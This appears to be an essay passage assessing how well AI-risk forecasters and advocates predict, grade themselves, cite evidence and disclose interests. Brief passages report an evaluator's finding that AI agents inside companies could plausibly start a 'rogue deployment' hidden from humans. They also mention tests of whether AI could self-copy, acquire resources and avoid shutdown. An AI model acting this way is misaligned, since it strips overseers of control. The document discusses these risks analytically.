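The best-known AI forecasters who also campaign are the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, owes some of his reputation to a 2021 blog post predicting the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he "got it all right", then lists exceptions. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he had predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected didn't happen.

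Scott Alexander was praising his own co-author, Kokotajlo, but readers can check Kokotajlo's old post. However, they have heard of that post because its forecasts did well, and when hundreds of people publish forecasts, a few will do well by luck. *2025 in AI predictions* collects many that failed, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which it marks mostly false. Kokotajlo's later forecasts are a fairer test, because people were already paying attention to him when he made them.

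*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and described the following years in great detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another co-author, says that vague statements are more likely to be true but that specific ones are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. Critics can check specific statements, and the group has now checked its own twice.

The first check was the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026. The group compared the pace of progress on each numerical prediction with the predicted pace, and put overall progress at roughly 65% of that pace. The scenario had AI models scoring 85% on a test of software repairs by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The scenario's leading company was three to nine months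 ahead of its rivals, but the group now thinks the top American companies are at most two months apart.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, and averaging by category gives 58 to 66%. The authors preferred the category method, which made their scenario look less accurate. They also reported that during 2025 they had pushed back their expected dates for advanced AI, which was inconvenient for people campaigning about an urgent danger.

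In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90%. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress had sped up, because the group had dropped some old predictions, including those about mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had done badly, and late-2025 computing, which had done fairly well. Its biggest numerical error was about how prominent AI would become in a public opinion survey. The group wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure. Perhaps it should have, but forecasters often find fault with a measure only after their prediction fails. The group also conceded that the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, although the scenario had predicted that it would.

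The August update shows how much a forecast can depend on a disputed fact about the present. The group wants to predict when AI will be so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

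*log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months*

That gives a date around May 2028. But Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound for today's uplift, based on a study by the testing organisation METR. Starting from 1.04, the quantity has to grow from 0.04 to 19. That takes almost nine doublings, or about 44 months, and moves the date to spring 2030. A forecaster who wanted to alarm people could choose the higher starting value and bring the date forward by nearly two years without saying anything a critic could easily disprove.

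The forecasters admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views when they chose such figures. They tried not to look at the results before choosing, although Lifland saw one set. They also say they hadn't previously been clear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. The new dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible.

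The AI Futures Project has policy aims of its own. It published proposals for American AI regulation eleven days before the August update, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Readers can still use its grades, because it published the predictions and a spreadsheet of results for others to regrade. An outside scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* also lists in advance what would make its writer change each grade, a safeguard the group could add.

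### Comparing the worried with the unworried

A single scenario can't show whether worried people generally forecast better than unworried ones. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, mentioned earlier, gives a broader comparison. Its 169 participants included specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear war and experienced forecasters known as "superforecasters". Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI.

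The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that have answers so far. Both groups underestimated AI. These are the chances they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
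| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the results would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the rapid improvement of language models probably affected all four, so together they may provide little more evidence than one question would.

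The specialists were further off than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the specialists did so by more. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast change in whatever they study, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

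Neither the typical specialist nor the typical superforecaster beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

Later forecasts complicate the comparison. In a survey about AI in 2025, respondents on average predicted a score of 88% on the software-repair test by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Where the whole group guessed too high, these people therefore probably missed by more. But people who expect human-level AI soon aren't necessarily worried about it. Someone may also expect high scores and still think human-level AI is decades away, because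 the tests leave out most of what people do at work.

People who worry about AI risk also disagree with one another about timing. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, credits Anthropic with making a prediction that can fail, but gives it around a 6% chance of coming true. It also says it would have been better if Anthropic had predicted some earlier steps, so that people could check its progress before the deadline.

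By 2026 superforecasters no longer expected advanced AI later than experts did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on its panel gave 2050 for artificial general intelligence, if it comes this century, and the median superforecaster gave 2047. To qualify, the AI has to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Most of these forecasters did not take part in 2022, so we can't tell how many people changed their minds.

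### From benchmarks to extinction

When the Institute compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, every correlation was close to zero. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because there were just 38 questions and participants differed little in accuracy. Still, nobody can yet use the tournament to show that better forecasters share their view of extinction risk from AI.

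We also have good reason to expect only a loose connection between test scores and extinction forecasts, because an extinction forecast combines several judgements and a test score bears mainly on one of them. Suppose a worried forecaster gives a 90% chance that somebody will build very powerful AI this century, a 40% chance that people will lose control of it if it is built, and a 50% chance that losing control would be catastrophic. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 18%. A sceptic who gives 50%, 5% and 5% gets about 0.12%.

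If AI progress astonishes the sceptic and he raises his first figure to 90%, his overall estimate rises only to about 0.22%, still 80 times lower than hers. He was wrong about the technology, but they disagree almost entirely about whether people would keep control of it and what would happen if they didn't. Questions about mathematics tests can't settle that, so questions about whether models evade monitoring, or whether companies fix the faults they find, would be more relevant.

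### What happens when opponents work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk, and published the results the next year as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. In the tournament, four months of discussion, with incentives for participants to share their best arguments, had also barely changed either side's views.

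The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments can't explain the disagreement. This fits Field's finding that short passages about the dangers barely changed experts' opinions.

The participants also looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and would do most to bring their estimates together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the researchers expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point. The groups agreed much more about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such an outcome might happen.

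The study was limited because its organisers chose people with extreme views, and because all the worried participants were specialists while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Their training may have influenced how they argued as much as their opinions about AI did. Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, presents the study as a way to explore the limits of such collaboration. The study also took a lot of skilled people's time and produced very little agreement. However, it gave listeners a list of the findings that each side had said in advance would change its mind, and by how much, which debates between campaigners rarely provide.

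### Evidence cited for a ban

People can check the experiments that advocates cite as well as their forecasts. In 2023, an anonymous blogger called 1a3orn checked the citations in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open-source language models, which anyone can download. The paper said such models might help people make biological weapons. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn concluded that none of the relevant citations gave good evidence for this. The best were statements from Anthropic, based on data that nobody outside the company could see. The rest ultimately relied on one experiment with no control group.

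An experiment without a control group can show that people got useful information from a model, but not that they couldn't have found it with a search engine. Members of the team that ran one such experiment accepted that it didn't show current open models significantly increased the danger from non-experts, but maintained that future models might. A commenter on *Propaganda or Science* agreed that the existing research was weak and biased towards alarm, but said that 1a3orn had exaggerated in places and understated the case for risk.

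In a better experiment three years later, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to do harmless biological tasks over eight weeks, with or without help from AI models. Both groups could use the internet. Few people in either group completed the central series of tasks. The AI group did no better on that series, though it did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The trial supports 1a3orn's complaint that advocates had claimed more than they knew.

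The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results may not apply to newer ones. So few people finished that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also tested novices, who may not be the people to worry about most. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the risk depends on whom the tools help most. A trained biologist might gain more from a model than a novice who has never kept cells alive. Finding that the policy paper's citations were poor evidence for a ban removed a reason to believe in the danger, but did not supply a strong reason to believe there was none.

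### Letting outsiders look

1a3orn couldn't check Anthropic's data. Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Anthropic had hired a consultancy to spend more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of its model. It also reported that Anthropic declined to comment further on the findings. Anthropic may have had good reasons for secrecy, since a full account might help someone build a weapon, but an outside evaluator can examine such evidence without publishing it.

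For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without humans knowing. Such a finding is more useful than a company's own warning, because METR doesn't sell the models, and more useful than a reassurance from someone who has never seen them.

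But he still has to trust METR, which calls its assessment the most rigorous independent one to date. He can't inspect the private information, and a company that dislikes a report can refuse access next time unless the law requires it. Many people are drawn to evaluating AI for catastrophic risks because they were already worried about them. A government could reduce these problems by guaranteeing access and letting a second team, including some sceptics, repeat a sample of the tests. That would cost more and expose more people to dangerous information.

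### Reports without recommendations

Evaluators can also leave policy recommendations to others. The *International AI Safety Report* does so, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. A reader who opposes licensing can use such a report without worrying that it is building a case for licensing. This separation also reduces the double counting described earlier, in which an adviser and a minister both adjust for a policy's cost.

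A report without recommendations can still reflect its authors' opinions. The AI report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, campaigns for stronger safeguards, so a sceptic may still question the selection of studies. Many authors with different views can check one another, but that takes time and tends to produce cautious language.

Governments can also interfere. Their representatives approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes it harder for governments to disown the findings later. In 2014, however, several governments objected to figures that broke down emissions by countries' income, because they feared the figures would affect negotiations over who should cut emissions. The panel removed the figures from a summary but kept them in the full report, which far fewer people read. Policy concerns therefore affected the summary despite a rule against recommendations.

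Forecasters who make no recommendations must still decide which policies their risk estimates assume. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts for two estimates, one assuming that organisations and governments added no new precautions and the other assuming practical precautions. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds, and could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Without new precautions, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. With practical precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%. The difference gives a minister an idea of what precautions might achieve, without requiring the experts to endorse any law.

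These figures are easy to misuse. "Catastrophic" included financial losses above $100 billion, which are very different from extinction. A campaigner who quoted the 10% without that definition would make the experts sound much more frightened than they were. Saeri and colleagues also say that the percentages summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated to how often such events happen.

### Declaring interests

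The same study says that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for it and reviewed its design but had no influence on the results. The core team declares no competing interests. The study notes that some of the expert contributors, many of whom are also authors, may work for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI. This disclosure is honest, but a count of how many experts worked for AI companies or campaign groups, with each group's average estimates, would be more informative.

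Forecasters should disclose their policy aims, since doing so takes little effort, but disclosure may not make audiences discount by the right amount. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by asking people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The advisers may have felt entitled to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

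A forecaster who declares her support for licensing should also publish the reasoning behind her estimate. Her record of past forecasts, if she has one, will help her audience more than the declaration does. She could be scored on conditional questions about the next two years, such as how many serious incidents companies will report if parliament passes a certain law and how many if it doesn't, although only the forecast whose condition is met could be scored. Scoring her extinction forecast isn't practical. For questions like extinction, some tournaments instead pay forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. That gives them a reason to answer carefully, but it can also reward them for sharing the group's mistakes.

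### What experts lose by keeping quiet

Some scientists go further and refuse to discuss policy at all. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles that scientists might take. A Pure Scientist publishes research and takes no interest in how people use it. A Science Arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions. An Issue Advocate argues for a particular choice, and an Honest Broker of Policy Alternatives explains what each of a range of choices would do. Van Sebille and colleagues used two of these roles to design their experiment on garden tiles.

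Pielke thinks the right role for a scientist depends on the dispute. If a tornado is approaching, everyone in the building wants to survive, so a forecaster who tells them where it is heading has given them nearly all the information they need. People who disagree about abortion don't disagree mainly because they lack facts, so more facts from a scientist won't settle the matter. The dispute over licensing AI models partly resembles both, because people disagree about the danger and about how much freedom to give up to reduce it.

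If the forecaster acted only as a Science Arbiter, she would say 10% when asked and then stop. But she might have spent years testing models and know that the inspections in a licensing bill would miss the faults that worry her most. If nobody thought to ask about that, a legislator who has never tested a model would have to guess how much of the danger licences would remove, even though the forecaster could have given a much better estimate.

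As an Honest Broker, she could tell parliament how much risk she expected to remain under licences, accident reports, compulsory insurance or no new law. This takes more knowledge than one person usually has, since she may know little about insurance or how paperwork affects small companies. Pielke thinks groups of experts with different backgrounds often do this job best. But a committee works slowly, and its members can leave out an option as easily as an advocate can.

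Pielke objects most to scientists who campaign while claiming only to report the facts. Openly supporting a policy is a legitimate role, and van Sebille and colleagues cite advice that scientists should say whether they are speaking as individual scientists, as ordinary citizens or for their field. The forecaster could publish her 10% estimate with its reasoning, estimate how much each proposed law would reduce the risk, and then say separately that she favours licences because she would accept slower progress for more safety. The listener, who wouldn't accept that trade-off, could reject her preference for licences and still use her reasoning and estimates.
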